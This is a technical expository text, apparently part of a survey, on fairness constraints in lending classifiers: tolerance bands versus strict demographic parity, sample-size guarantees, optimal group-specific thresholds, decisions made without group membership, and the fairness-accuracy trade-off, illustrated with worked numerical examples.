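How often ties prevent exact equality depends on how coarse the scores are. A decision tree gives everyone in the same leaf the same score, so large ties are normal. If almost every applicant has a different score, the lender can adjust the gap one person at a time, but the rates may still not match exactly because the lender can't approve a fraction of a person.

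### Finite data

A lender checks its rule on a sample of applicants and then uses it on other people. Suppose a rule accepts exactly half of each group in the population. In a random sample of 100 people from each group, the numbers accepted will match only about once in 18 samples, and the gap will typically be around seven points. Conversely, a rule with no gap in the sample will generally have some gap in the population. The only rules that guarantee a zero gap in every population are those that ignore the applicant, such as accepting everyone or giving everyone the same chance of acceptance.

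Woodworth and colleagues prove what a lender can learn from a sample instead. They study equalised odds, so the gap in their theorem is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Their procedure splits the sample in half. On one half, it finds the most accurate rule, within a chosen class of rules, whose gap in those data is below a small tolerance. A flexible class may contain rules that look fair on those data by luck, so the procedure then uses the other half to correct the rule by changing some of its answers at random, at different rates for each group. With probability at least 1 − q, the final rule satisfies

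gap in the population ≤ C × √( ln(1/q) / (n × p) )

where n is the size of the sample, p is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and true label, and C is a constant. The rule's error rate exceeds that of the best exactly fair rule in the class by at most a similar amount, with V + ln(1/q) in place of ln(1/q). V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. Halving either limit takes about four times as much data, and neither limit ever reaches zero.

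The theorem has several assumptions:

- The sample consists of independent draws from the population in which the lender will use the rule.
- The sample includes everyone's true label, which a real lender doesn't have for the people it refused.
- The class has a finite VC dimension.
- The class contains an exactly fair rule.

The last assumption is easy to meet because accepting everyone is exactly fair, but if the class contains nothing better, the theorem guarantees only about the same performance as accepting everyone. The theorem also covers only data requirements, and Woodworth and colleagues say that finding the most accurate rule is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class.

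Even checking a given rule takes a lot of data. To tell an exactly fair rule from one with a gap of at least α, they show that it is enough to have

n > 16 × ln(32/q) / (α² × p)

In the loan table, creditworthy applicants from group 0 are the rarest combination, with p = 30/200 = 0.15. For α = 0.10 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 69,000 applicants. Its constants are loose, and a few thousand would usually be enough. But the required number grows without limit as α approaches zero, so no sample is large enough to confirm that a gap is exactly zero.

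The same thing happens with positive rates. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove a limit on how far the population gap under their method can exceed the chosen tolerance. The limit holds with high probability and shrinks as the sample grows. For two groups and a 95 per cent guarantee, it is 0.39 with 10,000 applicants and still about 0.05 with a million. Actual results are much better than these guarantees. Zeng and colleagues ran their own method 1,000 times on Adult, a dataset often used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With a target gap of zero, the average gap was 0.008.

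Finite data are a good reason to allow some error when checking a rule, but not to set a target gap other than zero. The allowance should shrink as the sample grows. A band is also subject to sampling error, since a rule with a gap of 0.10 in the sample may well have a gap of 0.12 in the population.

### Differences regarded as legitimate

A decision-maker may also think that a gap of zero is the wrong target. Exact parity can reduce accuracy, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) notes, but the more basic objection is that the groups may differ in ways that ought to affect the decision.

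*Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The graduate school admitted men at a higher rate than women, yet more than half of its departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments. One department admits 60 per cent of applicants of either sex, and the other admits 20 per cent. If 75 of the men but only 25 of the women apply to the easier department, the university admits 50 men (45 + 5) and 30 women (15 + 15). The gap in admission rates is 0.20, although neither department treats men and women differently.

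Strict parity would require the university to favour women in at least one department or make the two departments equally selective. A band of ±0.10 would allow half of the gap. There is no reason to think this compromise sets the right limit, because the tolerance doesn't depend on how much of the gap comes from the choice of department. If the departments were equally selective but both discriminated against women, the gap could be 0.08 and the university would pass.

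When the decision-maker can name the legitimate cause of the gap, it is better to adjust for it directly, here by comparing men and women within each department, where the gaps are zero. Foulds and Pan recommend this whenever such a cause is known, and say that simply comparing positive rates is then inappropriate.

People may still disagree about whether the cause is legitimate, for instance if schools had steered girls away from the subjects taught in the easier department. Makhlouf and colleagues describe two worldviews behind this kind of disagreement. One holds that recorded qualities such as education and experience are a fair guide to what people are really like. The other holds that the groups are alike in underlying ability, and that their records differ because of circumstances outside their control. A band is most defensible when the decision-maker believes that some of the gap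 is legitimate but can't say how much or why.

### The case for strict parity

Strict parity has the advantage that nobody has to choose a tolerance. With a band, a lender and its critics could argue over whether the tolerance should be 0.05 or 0.10, and the lender has an interest in the answer. Nor does anyone have to choose between measuring the gap as a difference or as a ratio, because equal nonzero rates have a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. People can still disagree about which groups to compare and whether positive rates are the right thing to equalise.

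A tolerance can also make a lasting disadvantage permissible. Suppose 1,000 people from group 0 apply each year and the tolerance is 0.05. The lender may then accept 50 fewer of them every year than it would at group 1's rate, which is 500 people over a decade. If the gap came only from chance, it would sometimes favour one group and sometimes the other. But a lender that wants the most accurate classifier has a reason to use up the tolerance, and Zeng and colleagues' results on Adult show this happening:

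| Tolerance | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.008 |
| 0.04 | 0.033 |
| 0.08 | 0.074 |
| 0.12 | 0.115 |

Few researchers have defended parity explicitly, but Foulds and Pan do. They argue that many people value equality for its own sake, and that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to keep a disparity. In American employment law, they write, an employer may have to justify a disparity but doesn't have to justify parity. (This is a little too simple, since they also mention that applying different criteria to different groups can itself be illegal.)

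One argument for removing a gap is based on expected harm. A lender that removes a legitimate gap harms the advantaged group, which usually has more resources to bear the harm, while a lender that keeps an unjust gap harms the disadvantaged group. So when a gap is at least as likely to be unjust as not, removing it does less harm on average.

This argument is weaker than it looks. An applicant who loses a loan because of parity is close to the threshold and may be no better off than the person who gains one. The argument also supports narrowing the gap but does not show that the gap should be exactly zero, and Foulds and Pan limit it to changes that don't harm performance much.

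They recommend a strict constraint only when there is strong evidence that most of the disparity is unfair. Their clearest example is a program that St George's, a London medical school, developed in the 1970s and 1980s to screen applicants. Its designers adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90 per cent with the selection panel's, and because it copied the panel, it gave women and ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview. A tolerance is justified largely because it protects accuracy, but accuracy measured against the panel's decisions would not have been worth protecting in this case.

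A narrow band could give almost the same protection as strict parity without its practical problems. With a tolerance of 0.01, the lender above could turn away at most 10 extra people a year, instead of the 50 allowed by the wider band. The COMPAS experiment described earlier also supports this. For a large lender with finely graded scores, the argument holds, at least for the size of the disadvantage.

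A narrow band is a much less convincing alternative to exact equality when groups are small. With groups of 7 and 10 applicants, the smallest gap above zero is 1/70, or about 0.014, so a band of ±0.01 forces the lender to accept nobody or everybody, as exact equality would. A narrow band also forbids nearly all of the differences that a decision-maker might regard as legitimate. Someone still has to choose the width of the band, and a gap within it can still favour the same group every year.

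A lender can do better by aiming for a gap of zero and using the tolerance only for what it can't control. This means checking the total over time as well as each batch. Suppose 7 people from group 1 and 10 from group 0 apply each month. In the first month the lender accepts 3 from group 1 and 4 from group 0, a gap of 0.029. In the second it accepts 4 and 6, a gap of −0.029. Both months are inside a band of ±0.05, and over the two months the lender has accepted half of each group (7 of 14 and 10 of 20). If it accepted 3 and 4 every month, it would also stay inside the band, but group 0 would have the lower acceptance rate every month.

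## The most accurate classifier inside a band

Even a narrow band leaves a lender with many classifiers to choose from. It could accept everyone, draw lots, or score the applicants and set thresholds in countless ways. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes has a simple form. It uses the same scores as a lender with no fairness constraint, but compares them with a different threshold in each group:

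group 1: accept if the score is above 1/2 + t/(2p1)

group 0: accept if the score is above 1/2 − t/(2p0)

Here p1 and p0 are the groups' shares of all applicants, and the threshold shift t is a single number that depends on the band. When t is zero, both thresholds are 1/2. When t is positive, an applicant from group 1 needs a higher score than one from group 0.

Hardt and colleagues studied the best classifier under exact equality. Menon and Williamson extended the analysis to constraints with a tolerance in their preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), and in *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018). *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gave an explicit rule for finding t from the tolerance.

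Calling the classifier the most accurate assumes that the scores are correct, meaning that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 would repay. A real lender has only estimates, and its classifier will be worse to the extent that those are wrong. The formula also assumes that almost nobody scores exactly at a threshold, because breaking ties may require a lottery.

### From two bounds to one number

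An applicant with a score of s would repay with probability s. Accepting them is a mistake with probability 1 − s, and refusing them is a mistake with probability s. Accepting instead of refusing therefore adds 1 − 2s to the expected number of mistakes. This is negative when s is above 1/2, so a lender with no constraint accepts everyone who scores above 1/2 and nobody who scores below it.

With a band, the gap matters too. Accepting an applicant from group 1 raises the gap by 1/n1, and accepting one from group 0 lowers it by 1/n0. With n applicants in total, n1 = n × p1 and n0 = n × p0.

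The lender wants the lowest error rate with g ≤ u and g ≥ l. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each bound, which works like a price for crossing it. Call the multipliers λu and λl, neither of them negative. The lender then minimises

error rate + λu × (g − u) + λl × (l − g)

Since u and l are fixed, no decision changes λu × u or λl × l. Without these two terms, the lender minimises

error rate + t × g, where t = λu − λl

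Each of the two bounds has a multiplier, and the single number t is the difference between those multipliers. It can therefore be negative, as Menon and Williamson point out for their own version.

The lender can now decide about each applicant separately. Accepting someone from group 1 changes the error rate by (1 − 2s)/n and changes t × g by t/(n × p1). The lender should accept if the sum is negative:

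1 − 2s + t/p1 < 0, or s > 1/2 + t/(2p1)

In group 0 an acceptance lowers the gap, so the sign of t reverses:

1 − 2s − t/p0 < 0, or s > 1/2 − t/(2p0)

We still need to check that no other classifier inside the band does better. Suppose that t is positive and that these thresholds produce a gap of exactly u. Call their error rate E, and take any other classifier inside the band, with error rate E′ and gap g′. The thresholds give the lowest possible value of error rate + t × g, so

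E + t × u ≤ E′ + t × g′

Since g′ is at most u, E is at most E′. The same argument works when t is negative and the gap is exactly l.

Zeng and colleagues get to the thresholds through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests. The lemma finds the test that detects the most real effects for a given rate of false alarms. The two problems have the same structure, because in both of them the gain and the limited quantity are sums over individual cases. (Their corollary for positive rates prints the shift as t/p, without the 2. This is a misprint, since their general theorem gives t/(2p), as does the other 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues.)

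For a difference in positive rates, Menon and Williamson's thresholds become 1/2 + λp0 and 1/2 − λp1, where λ is their trade-off parameter. They equal the thresholds above when λ = t/(2 × p1 × p0).

The same result can be explained without multipliers. A lender that has to narrow the gap can refuse someone from group 1 or accept someone from group 0. If the groups are equal in size, both decisions narrow the gap by the same amount, so the lender should choose whichever adds fewer expected mistakes. It starts with the people whose probabilities are closest to 1/2 and moves the two groups' thresholds away from 1/2 at the same pace. At thresholds of 0.56 and 0.44, one more refusal from group 1 adds 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12 expected mistakes, and one more acceptance from group 0 adds 1 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.12. If the two amounts differed, the lender could reverse a few decisions in the group where each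 adds more mistakes, replace them with the same number in the other group, and have fewer expected mistakes at the same gap.

The starting threshold is 1/2 only because the derivation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. For a lender, a default usually costs more than a missed customer. Zeng and colleagues show that the method also works when false positives have weight c and false negatives have weight 1 − c. The starting threshold is then c, and the adjusted thresholds are c + t/p1 and c − t/p0. If a default costs four times as much as a missed customer, c is 0.8.

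The same form also applies to more than two groups. Under strict parity, each group a has a threshold of 1/2 + ta/(2pa). Zeng and colleagues prove that the shifts ta add up to zero, so with two groups they are t and −t.

### Finding the shift

A higher t raises group 1's threshold and lowers group 0's, so the gap either falls or stays the same. The error rate is lowest at t = 0 and can only rise as t moves away from zero in either direction, because the lender then overrides its own best guess for more people, and for people it is more sure about. The best shift is therefore the one closest to zero that brings the gap inside the band. There are three cases:

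| Gap with no constraint | Shift | Gap of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| between l and u | t = 0 | unchanged |
| above u | t > 0 | u |
| below l | t < 0 | l |

In the first case, the band does not reduce accuracy. The loan classifier has a gap of 0.12, so if it is already the most accurate one available, bounds of −0.15 and 0.15 would not change any of its decisions.

The third case, a gap below l, can occur only if l is above zero, as with the bounds of 0.15 and 0.25 mentioned earlier, because group 1 is defined as the group with the higher rate when no constraint applies. In practice, the case also comes up when someone numbers the groups before looking at the rates. For example, an auditor who always calls men group 1 will sometimes find a negative gap.

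For a band that includes zero, t never needs to be further from zero than the smaller group's share of applicants. If the smaller group is group 0 and t = p0, group 0's threshold is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The lender then accepts practically everyone in group 0, so the gap can't be above zero. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, use this limit in their grid search for t.

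### An example with uniform scores

Suppose the two groups are equal in size, with scores spread uniformly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. The base rates are the average scores, 0.60 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 0.

With no constraint, the lender accepts everyone above 0.5. In group 1, scores above 0.5 cover 0.5 of a range 0.8 wide, so r1 = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. In group 0, they cover 0.3 of a range equally wide, so r0 = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The gap of 0.25 is larger than the 0.20 difference in base rates, so a threshold can exaggerate a difference between groups even when every score is correct.

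For the error rate in group 1, we add up the chance of a mistake over all scores. It is s for the people the lender refuses and 1 − s for the people it accepts:

(∫ s ds from 0.2 to 0.5 + ∫ (1 − s) ds from 0.5 to 1) / 0.8 = (0.105 + 0.125)/0.8 = 0.2875

Group 0 is a mirror image of group 1, so it has the same error rate, and the overall error rate is 28.75 per cent.

Now let the lender impose an upper bound u. Both shares are 1/2, so t/(2p1) and t/(2p0) both equal t, and the thresholds are 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. The rates become

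r1 = (0.5 − t)/0.8 = 0.625 − 1.25t

r0 = (0.3 + t)/0.8 = 0.375 + 1.25t

and the gap is 0.25 − 2.5t. If we set this equal to u, we get t = 0.4 × (0.25 − u).

| Upper bound u | t | Thresholds | Rates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 28.75% |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 28.80% |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 29.20% |
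| 0 (strict parity) | 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 30.00% |

The error rates in the last column come from the people whose decisions change. In group 1 these are the people who score between 0.5 and 0.5 + t, a share of t/0.8 = 1.25t. Their average score is 0.5 + t/2, so refusing one of them adds 2 × (0.5 + t/2) − 1 = t mistakes on average. The error rate in group 1 therefore rises by 1.25t × t = 1.25t². It rises by the same amount in group 0, so the overall increase is also 1.25t². With t = 0.4 × (0.25 − u), this is

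added error = 1.25 × 0.16 × (0.25 − u)² = 0.2 × (0.25 − u)²

At u = 0.10 the formula gives 0.2 × 0.0225 = 0.0045, and at u = 0 it gives 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.0125.

With 10,000 applicants, a bound of 0.10 makes the lender refuse 375 more people from group 1 and accept 375 more from group 0. These 750 changed decisions raise the expected number of mistakes only from 2,875 to 2,920. The increase is small because the affected applicants score between 0.44 and 0.56, so the lender's original decisions about them were little better than guesses.

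The shift t also measures how quickly the error rate falls as the band widens, because the slope of the added error is −0.4 × (0.25 − u), which is −t. At u = 0.10, raising the bound by one percentage point should lower the error rate by about 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006, or six mistakes in 10,000 decisions (the exact figure is 5.8). The same increase prevents about ten mistakes near strict parity and almost none near u = 0.25.

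This doesn't depend on uniform scores. Write E(u) for the lowest error rate under an upper bound of u, and compare it with the lowest error rate under some other bound u′. The inequality from the derivation gives

E(u′) ≥ E(u) − t × (u′ − u)

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope −t. It touches the error curve at u and is never above it, so if the curve has a slope at u, that slope is −t. As the bound tightens, t never decreases, so each further point of narrowing reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

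Unequal group sizes change how the two groups share the adjustment. Suppose group 0 makes up a tenth of the applicants, with the same scores as before and u = 0.10. The shift is then 0.0216, the thresholds are 0.512 for group 1 and 0.392 for group 0, and the positive rates are 0.61 and 0.51. Group 0's threshold moves nine times as far as group 1's because each decision in a small group has a larger effect on its rate. Out of 10,000 applicants, the lender refuses 135 more people from group 1 and accepts 135 more from group 0, which is 1.5 per cent of group 1 and 13.5 per cent of group 0. The error rate rises by 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.45 when the groups were the same size.

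### On the edge of the band

In every row of the table where the bound made a difference, the gap was exactly u. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, prove that for a symmetric band, the best classifier has a gap exactly at the tolerance unless the unconstrained classifier is already inside the band, in which case the unconstrained classifier is the best one.

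If the unconstrained classifier's gap is outside the band, the most accurate classifier allowed by the band has a gap exactly at one of the band's limits. To see why, suppose a proposed classifier's gap is strictly inside. The lender could use the unconstrained classifier for a small random share of applicants and the proposed one for the rest. If the share is small enough, the gap stays inside the band. The error rate falls, because it is now a weighted average of the proposed classifier's error rate and the unconstrained classifier's, which is the lowest possible. So the proposed classifier wasn't the most accurate one the band allows.

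In the uniform example, the best classifier with a gap of 0.05 has an error rate of 29.55 per cent. If the lender follows the unconstrained classifier for a quarter of applicants, the gap rises to 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.10 and the error rate falls to 29.35 per cent. (The best thresholds for a gap of 0.10 do better still, at 29.20 per cent, and need no randomness.)

So if the unconstrained gap is 0.25 and the lender cares only about accuracy, a band of ±0.10 has the same effect as requiring a gap of 0.10.

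Only one bound can bind at a time, because the gap is a single number and can't equal both l and u unless they are the same. Denis and colleagues express this through the multipliers, whose product is always zero in their solution. Under strict parity, l and u are equal, so only the difference between the multipliers, t, matters.

Moving the other bound doesn't change the most accurate classifier, as long as it doesn't cross the first. In the uniform example, a symmetric band from −0.10 to 0.10, an asymmetric one from −0.02 to 0.10 and a cap of 0.10 with no lower bound all have the same best classifier, with thresholds of 0.56 and 0.44. A cap alone would permit the gap of −0.80 in an earlier example, but a lender that looks for the most accurate classifier under the cap will never choose one with that gap.

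### What the idle bound is for

The lower bound is still useful because lenders don't always find the most accurate classifier. In the uniform example the gap is 0.25 − 2.5t, so a lender that mistakenly sets t to 0.15, when 0.06 would have been enough, gets a gap of −0.125. This gap satisfies the cap of 0.10 but violates a lower bound of −0.10.

Such over-correction can happen in several ways. Many training methods replace the gap with a smoother quantity that is easier to optimise, and Menon and Williamson note that a guarantee for the substitute doesn't carry over to the classifier itself. Xue and Yu add random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy. The estimated gap then no longer falls steadily as t rises, so a search could return the wrong shift. To address this, they fit a non-increasing sequence to the noisy estimates.

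Menon and Williamson have another reason for using both bounds. If a lender reverses all its decisions, the gap changes sign. The loan classifier's gap of 0.12 would become −0.12, which satisfies a cap of 0.10 even though the disparity is just as large. They therefore require both a classifier and its reverse to pass the same test, which amounts to setting both a lower and an upper bound.

A lender can also choose the right thresholds for one population and then apply them to another. Suppose it keeps thresholds of 0.56 for group 1 and 0.44 for group 0, but next year group 1's scores have fallen and are uniform between 0 and 0.8, the same as group 0's. The rates are now 0.30 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 0, so the gap is −0.15. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone would have given a gap of zero, so the correction is now causing the disparity, and only the lower bound would reveal it. A lender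 that recalculated t on the new data would get t = 0.

When a lender has to satisfy several constraints at once, a bound that the unconstrained classifier satisfies may be the one that binds at the best classifier. In the uniform example with no constraint, the true positive rates are 0.78 in group 1 and 0.61 in group 0, a difference of 0.17. Under strict parity, which makes the positive rates equal, they are 0.67 and 0.75, a difference of −0.08. If the lender also has to keep the difference in true positive rates within ±0.05, the unconstrained classifier violates the upper bound, but the strict-parity classifier violates the lower one. With two constraints, the lender has to find two shifts, and Zeng and colleagues need seven cases to cover the possibilities for equalised odds.

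### When the classifier may not use group membership

So far, the lender could apply different thresholds to different groups, which requires knowing each applicant's group. The law may forbid this, or the lender may not have the information when someone applies. Suppose the lender knows the groups in its past data but can't use them for new decisions.

The derivation still works with one change. The lender doesn't know how an acceptance will affect the gap, but it can calculate the average effect. Let q be the probability that an applicant belongs to group 1, given their other characteristics. Accepting this applicant changes the gap on average by

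(1/n) × (q/p1 − (1 − q)/p0)

and the best threshold for them is

1/2 + (t/2) × (q/p1 − (1 − q)/p0)

Zeng and colleagues derive this formula, and Menon and Williamson have an equivalent one. The formula gives the earlier threshold for group 1 if q = 1 and for group 0 if q = 0. If q = p1, the applicant's characteristics reveal nothing about their group, and the threshold is 1/2. The score also changes, since it has to estimate the probability of repayment without using the group.

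Each applicant may now have a different threshold, instead of one of just two. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), which uses equal opportunity as its example, describes the correction as a prediction of the applicant's group. The correction's sign gives the more likely group, in a sense that suits the constraint, and its size reflects how confident the prediction is. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) uses the same person-by-person correction and handles several protected attributes at once.

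A band lowers accuracy more when the lender has to guess the group. In the uniform example, suppose that a score means the same thing in both groups, and that the lender knows which of two neighbourhoods each person lives in but not their group. At every score, 80 per cent of group 1 live in the north and 80 per cent of group 0 in the south. For scores between 0.2 and 0.8, q is therefore 0.8 in the north and 0.2 in the south, and the thresholds are 0.5 + 0.6t in the north and 0.5 − 0.6t in the south.

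To reduce the gap to 0.10, the lender now needs t = 0.167, with thresholds of 0.60 in the north and 0.40 in the south. The positive rates are 0.55 and 0.45, as before, but the error rate is 30 per cent, the same as under strict parity for the lender that knew the groups. Strict parity now raises the error rate to 32.2 per cent.

| Gap | Error rate, group known | Error rate, group guessed |
|---|---|---|
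| 0.25 | 28.75% | 28.75% |
| 0.10 | 29.20% | 30.00% |
| 0 | 30.00% | 32.22% |

This happens because part of each correction applies to people in the wrong group. A fifth of group 0 live in the north, and they need a score of 0.60 because most of their neighbours belong to group 1. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) similarly finds that methods with access to group membership usually achieve greater fairness, because their information about the group is more accurate.

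The lender may also treat members of the same group inconsistently. It refuses a member of group 0 from the north who scores 0.58 and accepts one from the south who scores 0.42. A lender that knows the groups never does this, since everyone in a group faces the same threshold. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that under strict parity, the best model for predicting a quantity, such as a salary, without using the group generally fails to preserve the order of people within a group. The model also relies on an estimate of the group, which they describe as indirect disparate treatment. Disparate treatment is the legal term for treating people differently because of their group. The estimate can draw on characteristics unrelated to the outcome, such as the neighbourhood here.

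They also find that, under strict parity and without access to group membership, the best classifier can accept someone it refused when standards were lower. This is odd because one would expect a lender that raises its standards to accept only some of the people it accepted before.

If a rule bars the lender from using group membership, the most accurate classifier that satisfies a binding band still raises the threshold for people who seem to belong to group 1, though less precisely than if it could use membership directly. The rule therefore doesn't give the lender a neutral way to satisfy the band. Any case for it must rest on other grounds, such as the view that an explicit difference in thresholds is wrong in itself. If the band doesn't bind, t is zero and the lender has no reason to guess anyone's group.

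Even then, ignoring the group can reduce accuracy, because the same fact may mean different things in different groups. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs an example. Suppose, for illustration, that in group 1, 90 per cent of people with some characteristic would repay and 10 per cent of those without it would, while in group 0 the percentages are reversed. A lender that knows each applicant's group can accept half of each group and be right nine times out of ten. If the characteristic is equally common in both groups and the lender doesn't know the groups, every applicant has a score of 0.5. A lender that loses more from a default than it earns from a good loan would then refuse everyone.

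## How much accuracy a wider band buys

As a lender widens the band from strict parity, the highest accuracy it can achieve rises until the band no longer binds, then stays constant. Widening the band never lowers this maximum, because a classifier that satisfies a narrow band also satisfies every wider one.

The curve flattens because each further point of narrowing lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before, as the threshold shift showed. In the earlier example with uniform scores, widening the band from 0 to 0.05 raises accuracy by 0.45 points, and widening it from 0.05 to 0.10 raises it by only 0.35. The last step to a gap of zero lowers accuracy the most because the lender has already changed its decisions on the applicants it was unsure about.

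The steps can also be equal, which makes the curve a straight line. Suppose the groups are the same size and the lender knows only which neighbourhood each applicant lives in. Four-fifths of group 1 live in the north and four-fifths of group 0 in the south, and 70 per cent of northerners but only 30 per cent of southerners would repay. If the lender accepts a share a of the north and a share b of the south, then

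gap = 0.6 × (a − b)

error rate = 0.5 − 0.2 × (a − b)

Strict parity forces a and b to be equal, which leaves the lender with an error rate of 50 per cent, no better than chance. Each 0.06 increase in the gap lowers the error rate by two percentage points, down to 30 per cent at a gap of 0.60.

Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025) generalise this extreme case in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*. They measure dependence on the group by mutual information, the amount a decision reveals about someone's group, instead of by a difference in rates. Under their condition, a decision that reveals nothing about the group can't use the data at all. But the condition requires the data to take exactly as many values as there are groups, as with the two neighbourhoods here, and most lenders know far more than that about an applicant.

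The rising part of the curve is a Pareto frontier, the set of classifiers that can't be made more accurate without widening the gap, or given a smaller gap without losing accuracy. A lender whose classifier is off the frontier can reduce its gap without losing accuracy.

### Measured curves

Zeng and colleagues measured such a curve on the Adult income data in 2024, with the method described earlier:

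| Tolerance | Accuracy | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 79.1% | |
| 0.02 | 79.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.04 | 79.7% | 0.3 |
| 0.06 | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| 0.08 | 80.3% | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 80.5% | 0.2 |
| 0.12 | 80.7% | 0.2 |
| 0.14 | 80.8% | 0.1 |

Raising the tolerance from zero to 0.10 prevents 14 mistakes per thousand predictions, and raising it further to 0.14 prevents only three more. These are averages over 1,000 repetitions, and the standard deviation of the accuracy never exceeded 0.1 points. As expected, accuracy gains shrink as the tolerance grows, although rounding hides any such change over the first four steps.

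The average gap of 0.008 reported at a tolerance of zero is most likely a small gap in the opposite direction, given without its sign, because in all the other rows the gap is 0.004 to 0.007 below the tolerance. Raising the tolerance to 0.02 gave an average gap of 0.013 and added 0.3 points of accuracy. If the sign is missing, the gap moved by about 0.02 in that step, as it did in the others, and not by the 0.005 that the reported figures imply.

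A binding band can also reduce accuracy in a second way, which doesn't appear in a curve calculated for a whole population. The lender has to estimate the shifted thresholds from a sample, and Zeng and colleagues prove that this can add errors beyond those from estimating the scores. A band wide enough not to bind avoids both losses.

The loss of accuracy has an exact formula for some models that predict a quantity, such as a salary. To measure how far apart two groups' predictions are, Wang and colleagues compare the median prediction in one group with the median in the other, the 90th percentile with the 90th percentile, and so on at every rank. The average size of these differences is called the Wasserstein distance of order 1. The distance of order 2 is their root mean square, which gives large differences more weight.

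Suppose the groups are equal in size and predicted salaries are $2,000 higher in group 1 at every rank. To halve the difference, the model lowers each prediction in group 1 by $500 and raises each one in group 0 by $500. If the original predictions were correct on average, this adds 500², or 250,000, to the mean squared error. To remove the difference completely, the model has to move every prediction by $1,000, which adds 1,000,000, four times as much. For the distance of order 2, the general formula is

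added error = p1 × p0 × (D − ε)²

where D is the distance with no constraint and ε is the tolerance. The formula for uniform scores, 0.2 × (0.25 − u)², has the same shape. In both, removing half the gap costs a quarter as much as removing all of it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 2,000 people in two equal groups, repeated 50 times. They fitted a separate model to each group, learned the adjustment on a second part of the data and measured the results on a third part. Setting the tolerance to half the original distance removed almost half the gap in the test data and added about a quarter of the squared error that exact parity added. A single simulation with three groups gave almost the same fraction.

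That is strong evidence that the method works as the formula predicts, but weaker evidence about other problems. In the neighbourhood example, removing half the gap can lose half as much accuracy as removing all of it. In a simulated classification task, Wang and colleagues lost 2.1 points of accuracy when they removed 35 per cent of the gap in scores, and 6.5 points when they removed 83 per cent. If the loss grew with the square of the reduction, the first figure should have been only about 1.1 points. However, their rule minimises squared error instead of the number of mistakes, and they ran this task only once.

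They also predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 working adults in California, with white and non-white people as the two groups. A tolerance of about half the original distance recovered 61 per cent of the accuracy lost under exact parity, compared with 75 per cent under the formula. Part of the shortfall arises because the software skips a step when no adjustment is needed. That step slightly reduces accuracy, so accuracy drops as soon as any adjustment is made. Without that drop, the figure would be about 69 per cent. Exact parity removed more than 90 per cent of the gap and lowered the share of variation in income that the model explained only from 58.2 to 57.4 per cent.

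### Estimating the curve from scores alone

A measured curve shows what one method achieved, and a better method might be more accurate at the same gap. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the frontier, which is the best accuracy any method could reach at each gap. They need each person's score and group, but not the true label or the characteristics behind the score.

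A correct score gives the chance that accepting or refusing an applicant is a mistake. Averaging these chances over all applicants gives the error rate for any pair of thresholds, without needing true labels.

The method randomly splits the scores into two parts. For a given threshold shift t, it estimates the groups' shares from the first part and works out both thresholds. It then calculates the gap and the error rate on the second part. The gap never rises as t rises, so the method can find the right shift by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of the possible range and discarding the half that can't contain the answer. Each value of t gives one point on the curve.

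Sharma and colleagues compared their estimate with four existing methods on three datasets. One was synthetic, with scores they could calculate exactly. For the image dataset CIFAR-10H, the scores were averages of the labels different people gave. For Adult, they used scores from a logistic regression. Over five runs, the estimated frontier had a lower error rate than three of the methods at the same gap, and it varied least from run to run.

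The fourth method, MIFPO, usually gave even lower error for demographic parity. The paper's explanation is that MIFPO optimises a substitute objective, which gives a lower bound on the error that real classifiers may be unable to reach. Its result can therefore fall below the true frontier, which no classifier can beat. Several of the other methods fell short of the best possible accuracy even when the band was too wide to constrain them. Some of the accuracy loss attributed to fairness in published comparisons may therefore come from inefficient methods.

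The accuracy of the estimate depends on the scores, which the paper's proofs assume are correct. That assumption holds for the synthetic data but not for a logistic regression on Adult. A lender that collected more information could get better scores and a different frontier. The amount of data needed also grows with the square of t, so the curve is hardest to estimate near strict parity, where it is steepest.

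### When the recorded labels are wrong

Some researchers doubt that there is any trade-off. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes both sides and credits Menon and Williamson with showing that a classifier can be both fair and as accurate as possible only if the true label is independent of the group. This is slightly too strong for positive rates. Suppose half of group 1 score 0.9, half of group 0 score 0.6, and everyone else scores 0.1. The base rates differ (0.50 and 0.35), yet the most accurate classifier accepts half of each group.

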